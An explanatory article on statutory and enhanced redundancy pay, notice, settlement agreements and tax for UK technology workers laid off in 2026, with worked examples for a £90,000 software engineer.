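# Redundancy pay for UK technology workers laid off in 2026

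## What redundancy means in the UK, and the technology job cuts of 2026

Redundancy pay is the money a UK employer owes an employee who loses their job because the job no longer exists. Layoffs.fyi, a public database of technology job cuts worldwide, recorded 125,759 people losing their jobs at 264 companies between 1 January and 6 August 2026, more than the 122,606 it recorded in all of 2025 (IBTimes UK, *Laid Off in 2026*, 2026).

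The companies that cut the most jobs are American, and they use the terms "layoffs" and "severance", the general US term for money paid to someone who is let go. Their UK staff have rights under British redundancy law, whichever terms the company used.

### How many jobs went

Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, started the Layoffs.fyi database in March 2020 and still maintains it. It lists job cuts that the media have reported, the company has announced or Lee has otherwise verified, and excludes rumours. Many cuts never reach the press, so Lee says the totals are probably too low.

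The running total can also go down. By 2 September it stood at 123,305 people at 289 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). That is 25 more companies than in early August but 2,454 fewer people, so some earlier entries must have been reduced. Totals for past years also change slightly. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* gave an earlier 2025 total of 122,549 people at 257 companies, compared with the later 122,606 at 278. On 2 September, 2026 was therefore ahead of 2025 by only 699 people, less than the total had fallen in the previous four weeks. The lead has probably grown since. Shelke (2026), in *Tech Layoffs 2026*, published in the Marathi newspaper Pudhari on 30 November, gave 129,488 people at 296 companies up to 7 September. If that figure comes from the same database,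 the lead by then was almost 6,900.

In August IBTimes UK projected about 210,000 job cuts for the full year and noted that rounds had become larger, at 476 people per company against 441 in 2025. The 2 September count implies a slower pace, with a total nearer 184,000 for the year.

Another tracker, TrueUp, has a more recent and much higher count. *Tech Layoffs 2026*, a TechRepublic article (Gonzales, 2026), reported it as 196,349 people by 23 October. The count includes cuts that companies have announced but not yet carried out, and it covers every kind of job at a technology company, from engineering to catering. The difference between the two trackers' totals does not measure growth in job cuts. Still, the cuts do not appear to have stopped in the autumn. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, put announced cuts by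 US employers in all industries at 75,321 in November, up from 43,994 in October. Technology was among the sectors where these cuts were concentrated.

None of these figures is specific to the UK. Oracle (close to 21,000 jobs), Amazon (17,267), Dell (11,000) and Meta (10,400) accounted for nearly half of the Layoffs.fyi total that Free Press Journal reported, but it is impossible to tell from a company's worldwide total how many of those people worked in the UK.

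### The legal definition

The definition of redundancy for Great Britain is in section 139 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. A dismissal is for redundancy if it is "wholly or mainly attributable" to one of these facts:

- The employer has stopped, or intends to stop, carrying on the business for which the employee worked.
- The employer has stopped, or intends to stop, carrying on that business in the place where the employee worked.
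- The need of the business "for employees to carry out work of a particular kind" has ceased or diminished, or is likely to. The fall can be across the whole business or only in the place where the employee worked.

Most technology cuts come under the last of these. The need for *employees* to do the work has to fall, but the amount of work can stay level or even grow. The section doesn't mention profits, losses or the employer's motive for wanting fewer people. *Redundancy*, a factsheet for employers from the accountancy body ACCA, summarises the test as whether the employer now requires fewer employees for the work than before.

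In its *Employment Income Manual*, HMRC, the tax authority, also tells staff to apply section 139 to all redundancy payments, whether statutory or not.

Section 139 covers England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has separate employment legislation, tribunals and payment limits, so figures for Great Britain may not apply there.

### Software, offshoring and data centres

Lee's separate *AI Layoffs Tracker* lists cuts that a company or the press has attributed to AI. Some were made to replace people with AI, some to raise money for AI investment, and some in response to a market that AI has disrupted. British law has no special category for any of these, so each cut has to meet the ordinary test for redundancy.

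Suppose a company has forty people answering customers' questions and installs a chatbot that handles most of the questions. Even if customers ask as many questions as before, or more, the company now needs only ten people to answer the rest, so the other thirty jobs are redundant.

In *Murphy v Epsom College*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 1984, a school installed a heating system that its resident plumber was not competent to run, so it dismissed the plumber and hired a heating engineer. The dismissal was for redundancy even though the school employed as many people as before, because the engineer's job was wholly different. According to ACCA, the new role must require skills that the employee lacks and could not learn through training within a reasonable time. A company that replaces manual software testers with machine-learning researchers could probably meet this condition. A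 company that replaces programmers with others who are quicker with AI coding tools would have a harder case, since the work looks much the same and a few weeks' training might have taught the dismissed programmers to use the tools as well.

An employee can also be redundant when software takes over only half of the job. ACCA cites *Packman Lucas Associates v Fauchon*, a 2012 Employment Appeal Tribunal case about a bookkeeper whose workload had fallen. The employer wanted to make the full-time post part-time. The bookkeeper did not have to accept, and the loss of the full-time post was a redundancy even though the firm still needed one bookkeeper.

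Moving work abroad is more straightforward, because section 139 refers to the place where the employee worked. If a company closes its engineering team in Manchester and hires the same number of engineers in Kraków, the Manchester engineers are redundant because the company no longer needs engineers there. The one complication ACCA mentions is that an employee's job may not have gone if the employer can require them to move to the new site.

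A redundancy can be genuine under section 139 even when a profitable company cuts staff to pay for data centres, though employees may well feel it is a sham because the employer plainly has the money. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) described Meta as laying off 8,000 workers to offset its AI investments. If a company decides to run a team of forty with thirty, its need for employees to do that work has fallen, whatever the reason for the decision.

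The employer still has to show a real reduction in its need for employees to do the work. Section 139 does not list saving money as a ground for redundancy. A company that dismisses ten expensive engineers and promptly recruits ten cheaper ones for the same work in the same office still needs ten engineers, and ACCA warns employers that such dismissals will be unfair. It gives the same warning about using redundancy to hide another reason for dismissal. An employee's conduct and competence do not affect whether the job is redundant. Financial trouble alone does not make a job redundant either. If a firm close to insolvency replaces its finance director with another, the first director has not been made redundant.

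This definition is broad, which helps both employees and employers. It makes more people potentially eligible for a redundancy payment, and it gives employers a lawful reason for dismissal. An employee cannot also win an unfair dismissal claim if the redundancy was genuine and the employer followed a fair procedure. An employee who argues that the redundancy was not genuine is in effect seeking unfair dismissal compensation instead of a redundancy payment.

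### Who counts as an employee

Section 139 applies to "an employee who is dismissed", and the word "employee" excludes a good part of the technology workforce. An employee is someone who works under a contract of employment. A freelance developer who invoices a company each month normally has no such contract, so the company owes no redundancy pay when the arrangement ends. ACCA says the same of agency staff and casual workers. An agency worker may have a contract of employment with the agency, but any redundancy claim would then be against the agency, not the technology company where they worked.

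To decide whether someone was an employee, tribunals look at how the arrangement worked in practice, not just at the label on the contract. They mainly consider whether the person had to do the work personally and how far the company controlled it. A "consultant" who worked full time for one company for years, under its managers and on its equipment, may have been an employee in law.

Employees also need two years' continuous service to qualify for statutory redundancy pay. An engineer who joined eighteen months ago can be legally redundant and have no right to it, though some employers choose to pay anyway.

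### Why a layoff email is not the end of the matter

In the United States an employer can often end a job with an email that takes effect the same day. British employers cannot safely do this. (In British employment law "lay-off" strictly means something milder, a period when the employer has no work for its staff and sends them home while their contracts continue.)

Legal Choices, a public information site run by legal regulators, advises that an employer should consult each person before deciding on redundancy, even when only a few jobs are at risk. For large cuts, the employer must also consult employees' representatives. For smaller cuts, ACCA recommends that the employer first write to tell the employee that the job is at risk. The employer then explains the business case at a meeting, and must not present the redundancy as final. Consultation normally lasts two to four weeks. The employer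 gives notice only at a further meeting, and the employment ends when the notice period does.

An employee in London who receives the same layoff email as colleagues in Seattle will therefore usually still have a job that afternoon. Their contract and salary continue, and they are "at risk of redundancy". If the company does end the contract immediately, the dismissal may well take effect, but the company will still owe notice pay and will have created a written record that it decided before consulting anyone.

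Some people at risk never become redundant, because the employer finds them another post. TechSpot reported that Meta might move a further 7,000 workers into AI-related roles. In the UK, an employee who unreasonably refuses a suitable alternative job loses the right to statutory redundancy pay. A tribunal would first compare the content, status and terms of the two jobs, then consider whether that particular employee had good reason to refuse, which might include family, health or the journey to work. An employee who accepts gets a four-week trial, and can still claim the payment if the job proves unsuitable and they leave during the trial.

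The trackers can count a job as lost when the company announces the cut, even though a British employee may still have weeks of employment left and some chance of staying.

### What a payout contains

People often speak of a redundancy payout as a single sum. It usually has several parts, and they rest on different rules.

| Part | What it is | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory redundancy pay | The legal minimum lump sum, which depends on age, complete years of service and capped weekly pay | Employees with at least two years' service |
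| Notice pay | Wages for the notice period, whether the employee works it, spends it at home or receives a lump sum instead | Employees with at least one month's service |
| Holiday pay | Pay for leave that the employee has built up and not taken | Any employee with leave outstanding |
| Enhanced redundancy pay | Anything the employer pays above the statutory minimum | Employees whose contract promises it or whose employer chooses to pay it |
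| Tribunal awards | Compensation for unfair dismissal, or a protective award for failure to consult properly on large cuts | Employees who bring a successful claim, or whose representatives do |

The legal minimum notice period, according to Legal Choices, is one week for anyone employed for between one month and two years, then one week for each full year of service, up to twelve weeks. A contract can provide for more notice, but not less. The cap on weekly pay in the statutory redundancy formula does not apply to notice pay, so a well-paid engineer with only a few years' service may receive more in notice pay than in statutory redundancy pay.

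A failed startup, or another employer that has run out of money, may be unable to pay any of this. Its employees can then apply to the government for redundancy pay, unpaid wages, notice pay and holiday pay.

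## Statutory redundancy pay and what it yields on a technology salary

The statutory payment is the one part of a payout that employees can work out without looking at their contract.

### The formula

Section 162 of the Employment Rights Act, under the heading *Amount of a redundancy payment*, sets the payment at:

- half a week's pay for each full year of service below the age of 22
- one week's pay for each full year from 22 to 40
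- one and a half weeks' pay for each full year from 41 onwards

An employee with less than two years' continuous service gets no statutory redundancy pay. Only the most recent twenty years of service and weekly pay up to a cap count towards the payment. In Great Britain, *The Employment Rights (Increase of Limits) Order 2026* (2026) raised the cap from £719 to £751 for dismissals on or after 6 April 2026.

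The maximum statutory payment is £22,530. It goes to someone whose last twenty years of service all came after their 41st birthday, so they must be at least 61. They get one and a half weeks' pay for each of those years, which makes 30 weeks at the capped rate of £751. GOV.UK's guide to redundancy rights gives the same maximum, which is well under the £30,000 of redundancy pay that is normally tax-free.

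Northern Ireland has the same age bands and a higher cap on weekly pay. The Department for the Economy's *Minister announces increase in limits for unfair dismissal and redundancy payments* (2026) gives the cap as £783 from 6 April 2026, up from £749. The maximum statutory payment there is 30 × £783 = £23,490.

According to *Redundancy pay*, a guide from the public advice and conciliation service Acas, a "week's pay" includes basic salary, overtime guaranteed by the contract, and any contractual bonus or commission. If pay varies, the employer takes an average over twelve weeks. For someone on maternity or other family leave, the payment is based on their normal contractual pay, not the lower amount they have been receiving. These rules could matter a good deal to a customer support worker on £600 a week plus commission, but they make no difference to anyone whose basic pay is over the cap.

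### Three technology workers

Suppose a software engineer in London is 34, earns £90,000 a year and is made redundant after six full years' service. All six years fall in the one-week band, so the engineer gets six weeks' pay. A week's salary is about £1,731, but only £751 of it counts, so the payment is 6 × £751 = £4,506. Without the cap it would be about £10,385. The capped payment is 5% of a year's salary, or a little over two and a half weeks of actual pay.

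A colleague aged 45 with twelve years' service gets more. The four years worked after turning 41 count for six weeks' pay and the other eight years count for eight, so the total is fourteen weeks at £751, or £10,514. The amount is the same for any salary of at least £39,052, which is £751 a week.

A third employee, in their thirties, has 23 months' service and gets nothing. One more month would have brought two weeks' pay, or £1,502.

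### How technology pay compares with the cap

The engineer's £90,000 salary is high, but employers do advertise it. An analysis of UK jobs by the recruitment site Totaljobs, reported in the trade magazine Employee Benefits, found median salaries of £90,000 for Python developers and £75,000 for AI software developers. IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineering Job Trends* (2026) gave a median of £70,000 for permanent vacancies requiring software engineering skills in the six months to 11 April 2026. Only a tenth of these offered less than £45,000. The pay research firm IDR (2026) put median pay for data scientists at £52,400 in July.

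The table applies the formula to these salaries and to £33,500, which Totaljobs found to be roughly the median across all advertised jobs. Each employee has six years' service, all worked between the ages of 22 and 40.

| Annual salary | Six weeks of actual pay | Statutory payment | Share of pay that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| £33,500 (all advertised jobs, median) | £3,865 | £3,865 | 100% |
| £45,000 (software engineering, 10th percentile) | £5,192 | £4,506 | 87% |
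| £52,400 (data scientists, median) | £6,046 | £4,506 | 75% |
| £70,000 (software engineering, median) | £8,077 | £4,506 | 56% |
| £90,000 (the engineer) | £10,385 | £4,506 | 43% |

Advertised salaries are offers to new recruits and may differ from what employers pay the people they lay off. But the tenth percentile is almost £6,000 above the annual equivalent of the cap, so the cap very probably reduces the payment for nearly all software engineers who qualify. Adverts don't show how long people stay in a job, so they can't be used to count the technology workers who have less than two years' service.

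The £751 weekly cap is now also below typical full-time pay. Median full-time earnings were £766.60 a week in April 2025, according to official figures reported by Employee Benefits, so more than half of full-time employees were already earning more than the cap a year before it took effect.

The gap has probably widened since. The law requires ministers to adjust the cap each April in line with the retail prices index for the previous September, which raised it by 4.5% in 2026. Median hourly pay rose by 5.9% in the year to April 2026, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Low pay has stopped falling for the first time in 15 years*. If full-time weekly pay grew at the same rate, its median would now be about £812.

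Governments have occasionally raised the cap by more than indexation required. In October 2009 ministers raised it from £350 to £380 to soften the effects of the recession, then skipped the next annual change (Personnel Today, 2010). The April 2026 rise was ordinary indexation. On 28 November the law firm Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors listed the redundancy limits for April 2027 as still to follow (*April 2027 Rate Changes*, 2026).

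### Notice

With six years' service, the engineer gets six weeks' statutory notice. The £751 cap does not apply to notice pay, so those weeks are paid at full salary and come to £10,385, more than twice the statutory redundancy payment. The two payments together bring the legal minimum to about £14,891. If the contract provides for three months' notice, the notice pay alone is £22,500.

The 45-year-old with twelve years' service gets twelve weeks, the most the statute provides. The employee with 23 months gets one week.

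If the engineer works the six weeks' notice, the money is ordinary salary. It feels more like part of a payout if the company sends the engineer home, or ends the contract at once and makes a payment in lieu of notice, because the engineer can start looking for another job straight away. According to GOV.UK's guide, an employer can insist on payment in lieu only if the contract provides for it. If the contract doesn't mention it, the employer can still offer it, and an employee who accepts should get full pay and any contractual extras.

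Employees who will have two years' service by the end of their notice can also take reasonable time off to look for work or arrange training. For all the time taken off during the notice period, the employer has to pay at most 40% of one week's pay, which is two days' pay for someone who works a five-day week.

### The date that decides the payment

Age, service and the cap all depend on the statutory "relevant date". Under *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 145* (1996), this is normally the day the notice expires, not the day the layoff email arrived. If the employer ends the contract without notice, the relevant date is the day the termination takes effect, but the law still counts the statutory notice period the employer should have given as service.

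Those extra weeks can add a whole year to the calculation. Acas gives the example of someone who leaves after eight years and eleven months with payment in lieu of notice. Eight weeks' statutory notice takes the total past nine years, so the employer must pay for nine. If the engineer had left in the same way after six years and eleven months, six weeks' notice would have taken the total past seven years and raised the payment from £4,506 to £5,257.

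The addition is limited to *statutory* notice, even if the contract provides for more. This could decide whether the employee with 23 months' service gets anything. Brightmine's *Relevant dates for the purposes of redundancy* notes that the two years must be complete by the relevant date. If the contract gives this employee three months' notice and the company lets it run, even with the employee at home throughout, service reaches 26 months and the company owes £1,502. If the company instead ends the contract immediately and pays the three months in lieu, the law adds only one week, and the employee is still about three weeks short. An employee close to two years therefore has reason to ask which the company intends to do.

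The relevant date also determines which weekly pay cap applies. For an engineer given notice in February 2026, the cap was £719 if the notice expired on 31 March and £751 if it expired on 10 April. Over six years' service the difference is £192. The cap is less certain for someone dismissed without notice in late March, because section 145 adds the missing notice period only for the purposes of certain listed provisions.

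To apply the age bands, the employer counts whole years backwards from the relevant date and ignores any months left over at the start of the employment. A year in which the employee turned 41 counts at the lower rate because they were not 41 for all of it.

Suppose an employee joined on 1 January 2020, turned 41 on 1 July 2023 and left on 30 June 2026. The correct method is to count back from the leaving date, which gives three full years from the age of 41 and three before it, or seven and a half weeks' pay. Counting forwards from the joining date would put the birthday in the middle of a year and give only seven weeks' pay. At the current cap, the difference is £375.50.

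### How an employee can lose the payment

In *Mr L Norman v LPW Europe Limited* (2020), a worker lost his whole statutory redundancy payment because he refused his employer's offer to renew his contract immediately. An employment tribunal in East London found that the offer was a suitable alternative job for him and that his refusal was unreasonable.

The employer must have made an actual offer, though, and an invitation to apply for vacancies is not enough. The law firm Gateley, in *A guide to alternative employment in redundancy*, advises employers to make an offer even to an employee who has already said they don't want another job. If the engineer's company sends a link to its internal jobs page and the engineer ignores it, the company will probably still have to pay the £4,506. If it offers a post on its AI team at the same salary and grade in the same office, starting as soon as the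 old job ends, an engineer who refuses is much more likely to lose the payment.

Trying the alternative job is usually safer than refusing it, as long as an employee who finds it unsuitable gives notice within the four-week trial. The employer and employee can extend the trial for retraining, which could well be necessary for a move into machine learning, but they must agree the extension in writing before the trial starts.

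Leaving early is another risk, especially for engineers who find work quickly. Flanagan, in *How to calculate your redundancy pay*, a guide for the consumer organisation Which?, warns that employees who leave before their notice ends lose the payment. The warning is sensible but slightly too broad, because section 145 covers some employees who give their own notice after the employer has given theirs and whom the law still treats as dismissed. Their relevant date is the day their own notice expires. An employee with a new job to start is safer with the employer's written agreement to an earlier leaving date, including confirmation that the redundancy payment stands.

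Dismissal for misconduct during the notice period also ends the entitlement, and an employee who waits too long to claim can lose it too. The employee generally has six months from the end of the job to act, and Flanagan explains that a written claim to the employer within that time preserves the right to go to a tribunal later. The employer has to explain in writing how it worked out the payment, so the employee can check the age bands and the date.

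### When the employer is insolvent

The government's Redundancy Payments Service would still pay the engineer the full £4,506 in statutory redundancy pay.

The engineer would lose out on notice pay. The 2026 Order also applies the £751 weekly limit to other debts that the government covers by the week, so six weeks' notice pay falls from £10,385 to at most £4,506. The government would pay the engineer no more than £9,012 for redundancy and notice combined, compared with £14,891 from a solvent employer. The same weekly limit applies to unpaid wages.

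The engineer can still claim the rest from the insolvent company. According to guidance from the transport union TSSA, such claims rank as either priority or unsecured debts, and employees need the consent of the administrators or the court before starting tribunal proceedings. An unsecured claim against a startup that has spent its investors' money may well be worth very little.

TSSA also warns that a government redundancy payment breaks continuity of service. If a buyer rescues the business and takes the engineer on, the six earlier years no longer count, and the engineer needs two more years to qualify.

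Some startups stop trading without entering formal insolvency. Their former staff can bring a tribunal claim, according to Acas, or apply to the Redundancy Payments Service if the company later registers as insolvent. Neither route provides money quickly.

### The case for the formula and the case against it

The formula leaves little to argue about, because nobody has to assess how long the engineer will take to find another job or how much the employer can afford. A contract cannot reduce or waive the payment. The cap limits how much a small employer has to pay when it may be short of money, and how much the government has to pay if the employer fails.

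For people on lower pay, the formula works reasonably well as a minimum. In one example from GOV.UK's calculator, *Calculate your statutory redundancy pay*, a 36-year-old earning £579 a week with seven years' service gets seven full weeks' pay, or £4,053. With the same service, the engineer would get £5,257, only 30% more on three times the salary. A defender of the cap could reasonably argue that people on £90,000 have had more chance to save and are better placed to negotiate a long notice period.

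That defence is weaker because the cap now affects more than half of full-time employees, not only high earners. As long as the cap rises with prices, that proportion will grow whenever pay rises faster than prices.

The age bands are also open to question. An engineer aged 47 with the same six years' service and the same salary would get nine weeks' pay, or £6,759, which is £2,253 more than the 34-year-old. The extra pay has some justification if older employees take longer to find new work, but they all get it, including those who start a new job within days.

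The two-year rule looks harsher than the cap because employees with less than two years' service get no statutory redundancy pay at all. It also looks increasingly inconsistent with the rest of employment law. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *New compensation limits from 6 April 2026* (2026), expects the service requirement for unfair dismissal to fall from two years to six months on 1 January 2027, but the change does not cover redundancy pay.

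For a well-paid engineer, however, the two-year rule costs much less than the cap. The employee with 23 months' service misses out on £1,502, which is less than one week's pay on a £90,000 salary, while the cap costs the engineer with six years' service £5,879. Someone on £579 a week loses nothing to the cap, but would lose two full weeks' pay by missing the two-year mark by a month.

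## Enhanced packages, settlement agreements and tax

The engineer on £90,000 with six years' service can count on about £14,891 before tax, and more than two-thirds of that is notice pay. Many employers pay more, but whether an employee can insist on the extra money depends on how the employer promised it.

### Contract, custom or goodwill

LexisNexis' *Non-statutory redundancy pay*, a guidance note for lawyers, lists three ways enhanced redundancy pay can arise. The contract may provide for it, the employer may have paid it so consistently that it has become an implied term of the contract, or an employer with no scheme may offer it when it makes redundancies. An employee can enforce an express or implied term, but an employer has no obligation to make a one-off offer.

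A written promise may appear outside the signed contract. The law firm Kingsley Napley gives the example of a redundancy policy in the staff handbook, which can be contractual. Which?'s *What can you expect to get as part of a redundancy package?* (2026) advises employees to check the handbook, the intranet and company policies as well, and to find out whether the statutory payment counts towards the contractual one. If a policy promised the engineer ten weeks' pay, or £17,308, the engineer would receive £4,506 less in total if the statutory payment counted towards that sum. An employer that refuses to pay a contractual sum is in breach of contract, and the employee can claim the money in a tribunal or the county court.

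A right to enhanced pay based on custom is harder to prove. Kingsley Napley cites *Peacock Stores v Peregrine* as a case where such a right was implied. A tribunal will consider how often the employer paid the higher amount, whether it used the same formula each time, and what it told staff. A company that has cut jobs every year since 2022 on the same published terms may well be creating a custom, while a startup making its first redundancies has none. Brightmine advises employers to make clear that enhanced payments are discretionary, which helps their case but doesn't always decide it.

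If the employee has no contractual right to more, anything above the minimum is "entirely at the employer's discretion", according to the law firm Clarkslegal (2023). The employee can still negotiate, and extras that cost the employer little, such as a fuller reference or continued use of company benefits, may be easier to get than money. Once both sides sign an agreement, the employee can enforce it.

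### What employers pay

Surveys suggest that about half of UK employers pay more than the minimum, but the figures are old, second-hand or based on small samples, and none is specific to technology.

The most detailed figures on enhanced redundancy pay date from the pandemic. Incomes Data Research's *Over half of employers improve on statutory redundancy terms* found that 54% of employers surveyed paid more than the statutory minimum, including half of those in private services and 74% of those that recognised a trade union. Few technology companies recognise a union, and the proportion among employers without one must have been below 54%. Only twenty employers in the sample paid more than the minimum, which implies about 37 respondents, so a few different answers could have shifted these percentages noticeably.

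The Global Recruiter, a trade magazine, gives a lower figure of 43% and reports that 37% of employers use enhanced pay to encourage volunteers. It took both figures from a report by the careers company Zety, which drew on data from YouGov and from the CIPD, the professional body for human resources. Brightmine surveyed employers on the same question in November 2019 for *Does your organisation's redundancy compensation exceed the statutory minimum?*, but only its subscribers can see the results.

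The proportion may not have changed much in a long time. Employee Benefits reported a CIPD and KPMG survey from around 2008 in which 50% of employers offered more than the minimum. The weekly pay cap was then £330, and the average redundancy cost £8,981 in the private sector and £17,926 in the public sector.

### How employers design a scheme

Many schemes start from the statutory formula, partly because of age discrimination law. The statutory age bands treat a 45-year-old better than a 34-year-old, and the law allows this. According to ACCA, an employer's own scheme gets the same protection if it keeps the statutory structure and makes it more generous in one or more of these ways:

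- It ignores the cap on a week's pay or uses a higher one. The engineer would get £10,385 with no cap.
- It multiplies the weeks for each year of service, for example by paying one, two and three weeks in the three age bands. The engineer would get twelve weeks, or £9,012 with the cap and £20,769 without it.
- It multiplies the total, for example by doubling it.

Any other design is unlawful if it puts an age group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot objectively justify it. Brightmine warns that all other designs need this justification, which is a little too broad. A scheme that pays everyone two weeks per year of service tends to favour older staff, who have had more time to build up service, so the employer would need a good reason for it.

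A flat minimum favours people with short service. In the City AM article *Revealed*, Ward-Brennan (2026) described an internal memo on the redundancy terms KPMG offered in the UK this year. The accountancy firm planned to cut about 440 assistant managers in audit and 120 roles in advisory. Everyone affected would get at least eight weeks' basic salary, including any statutory redundancy pay. KPMG dropped the two-year service requirement and used actual weekly pay without the £751 cap. It also paid for notice where that applied, but nobody who left would get a full-year bonus for 2026.

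On those terms, the technology employee with 23 months' service, who gets nothing under the statute, would get £13,846 on a £90,000 salary, the same as the engineer with six years' service. Some of KPMG's longer-serving staff complained that the terms gave too little weight to service, according to Scottish Financial News' *Big Four firms offer enhanced redundancy packages amid cost-cutting drive* (2026). KPMG said it had improved its offer after consulting them.

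Deloitte, a rival firm, asked for volunteers from nearly 200 audit roles and reportedly offered up to eight months' full pay. On a £90,000 salary, eight months' pay is £60,000, more than thirteen times the engineer's statutory payment. Unlike an employer making compulsory cuts, one seeking volunteers has to offer enough to persuade people to leave. Volunteers keep their statutory rights because, as Scottish Financial News notes, the law treats voluntary redundancy as a dismissal.

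Accountancy firms had a particular reason to offer generous redundancy packages. They rely on 15% to 20% of staff resigning each year, Ward-Brennan reported, and a weak job market had left them with too many people. Their terms are evidence of what large UK employers of well-paid professionals were willing to pay in 2026, but a technology company may offer much less.

### What the employee signs

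Employers often want a binding agreement not to bring claims in return for the extra money. Clare Brennan, a partner at Hunters Law, explained in the firm's *Clare Brennan discusses redundancy and settlement agreements with City AM* (2026) that the higher payment gives the employee an incentive to sign.

A settlement agreement normally begins with a draft from the employer during or after consultation. The draft sets out the leaving date and each payment, and usually includes a reference and a confidentiality clause. Acas recommends giving the employee at least ten calendar days to consider it. The employee can refuse the offer or ask for more.

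Statutory redundancy pay, notice pay and holiday pay are due whether or not the employee signs a settlement agreement, so only the extra money matters when deciding whether to give up legal claims. If the engineer's company offers two weeks' actual pay for each year of service, a total of £20,769, then £16,263 of that is extra. If the contract already promises the full £20,769 unconditionally, the company is offering nothing new, and the engineer can ask for more before signing.

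The employee must then take independent advice. Under section 203 of the Employment Rights Act, an agreement to give up statutory employment claims is generally void without it, unless the parties settle through Acas. The adviser can be a solicitor, or a union official or advice-centre worker whose organisation has certified them to give this advice. They must be insured and cannot be acting for the employer. Employers often contribute to the fee, although the law doesn't require it.

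The adviser has to explain the terms and their effect, particularly on the employee's ability to go to a tribunal, but doesn't have to say whether the offer is a good one. An engineer who thinks the company chose them unfairly for redundancy may want to ask the adviser what a claim might be worth, and check whether the fee covers that advice.

The agreement must identify the claims it settles. A waiver of "all claims" is not enough for statutory rights, so these agreements contain long lists of claims, such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages, many of which are irrelevant to the person signing. The list can also include statutory redundancy pay. An ordinary contract cannot waive that payment, but a valid settlement agreement can settle a claim to it, so the employee should check that the sums the employer will pay include the statutory amount.

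A settlement agreement cannot remove an employee's right to make whistleblowing disclosures protected by the Employment Rights Act, and a confidentiality clause cannot stop anyone reporting a crime to the police. Employees also normally keep the right to claim for pension benefits they have already built up and for injuries they don't yet know about. If the employer fails to pay, the employee can sue for breach of the agreement.

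### KPMG's £100 voucher

The Irish Times' *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI* (2026) reported a further round of cuts in September, six months after the firm put nearly 600 jobs at risk. In October, Hale's TechRadar article *KPMG lays off 200 workers and offers £100 voucher* (2026) relayed an insider's account that KPMG planned to offer departing workers £100 to waive certain legal rights, described in the headline as "appeal and claims rights". The two articles probably concern the same round.

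The exact terms of the waiver are unconfirmed, and they affect whether it is binding. A worker can agree, without taking legal advice, not to use an employer's internal appeal procedure, and £100 might seem reasonable to someone who never meant to appeal. But if KPMG asked workers to give up the right to bring an unfair dismissal claim by accepting a voucher, without independent advice and the other section 203 conditions, the waiver would not bind them and they could still go to a tribunal.

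If the voucher came with a full settlement agreement and proper advice, the waiver could be valid even for £100, because the law sets no minimum payment for giving up a claim. It would be a very bad bargain if the £100 was the whole payment, but not if it was a small addition to a much larger package.

### What is taxable

The first £30,000 of a genuine redundancy payment is free of income tax and National Insurance. This limit applies to statutory and enhanced redundancy pay combined. Which? says only that the first £30,000 "may be" tax-free, and the caution is justified because a payout usually includes money that the exemption doesn't cover.

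Notice pay (including a lump sum in lieu of notice), holiday pay, unpaid salary and bonuses are taxable in full. Employees pay income tax on redundancy pay above £30,000, as Derbyshire County Council's staff guidance, *Redundancy frequently asked questions*, states, but they pay no National Insurance on the excess.

Since April 2018, employers have had to tax an amount equal to basic pay for any notice the employee was entitled to and did not work, whatever the payment is called. Suppose the engineer's company ends the job immediately and pays £25,000 as "compensation" in place of both notice and enhanced redundancy pay. About £10,385 is taxable as six weeks' notice pay, and the remaining £14,615 can come under the exemption. Settlement agreements commonly require the employee to reimburse the employer if HMRC later asks for more tax, so the engineer has good reason to check how the agreement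 divides the total.

The table shows what the engineer would keep under four offers, each including six weeks' notice pay of £10,385. It assumes the engineer pays the 2026–27 rates for England and earns enough in the rest of the tax year to pay 40% income tax and 2% National Insurance on the notice pay, leaving £6,023 of it. Holiday pay would be extra.

| Offer | Redundancy payment | Total before tax | Total after tax |
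|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | £4,506 | £14,891 | £10,529 |
| Twice the statutory payment | £9,012 | £19,397 | £15,035 |
| Eight weeks' actual pay (KPMG's minimum) | £13,846 | £24,231 | £19,869 |
| Two weeks' actual pay per year of service | £20,769 | £31,154 | £26,792 |

The last offer leaves the engineer with about two and a half times the legal minimum. All of the extra £16,263 is tax-free because the redundancy payment is still below £30,000. The company would have to pay about £28,000 in salary for the engineer to take home the same amount. But if the scheme applied the £751 cap, two weeks per year would come to only £9,012, twice the statutory payment.

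An engineer who goes several months without work would probably pay less tax on the notice pay than the table assumes, and can reclaim any excess tax the employer deducted. An engineer in Scotland, where income tax is higher at this salary, would keep slightly less.

For payments above £30,000, the date of payment can change the tax bill by thousands of pounds. Deloitte's reported offer would give someone on this salary a redundancy payment of at most £60,000, of which £30,000 would be taxable. If the engineer has £90,000 of other taxable income that year, the tax on the payment is £16,000. That is £12,000 at the 40% rate, plus £4,000 because the tax-free personal allowance shrinks once income passes £100,000. If the company instead paid after 6 April, in a tax year when the engineer had no other income, the bill would be £3,486. Few people would stay out of work for a year to get the full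 saving of £12,514, but someone leaving in March could reasonably ask to be paid in April. The employer can also pay the taxable part directly into a pension, normally free of immediate tax, if the engineer has enough pension allowance left.

### Unvested shares and bonuses

Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's property) in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest, but some plans let part or all of the remaining award vest on redundancy. This depends on the plan's rules, which may be subject to American law for staff of an American company.

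A Texas appeal ruling of 13 November 2026 shows how much can depend on whether a departure counts as "redundancy". *Shell worker passes on two London roles, loses years of unvested bonuses* (Santiago, 2026) describes a trading manager who had moved from London to Houston and held six awards, each with a three-year vesting period. The awards lapsed if the manager left before they vested, unless the reason was redundancy. The manager asked to return to London, declined a role there at the same grade, did not pursue another, and then left. Shell treated this as a resignation.

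The court agreed with Shell, because the company still wanted the manager and had not eliminated the Houston job. It also refused to read Shell's UK redundancy policy into the awards, which did not mention it. The ruling has no authority in Britain, and most people in a layoff will find it easier to show that their job has gone. But a British employee could also wrongly assume that a generous redundancy policy protects their shares.

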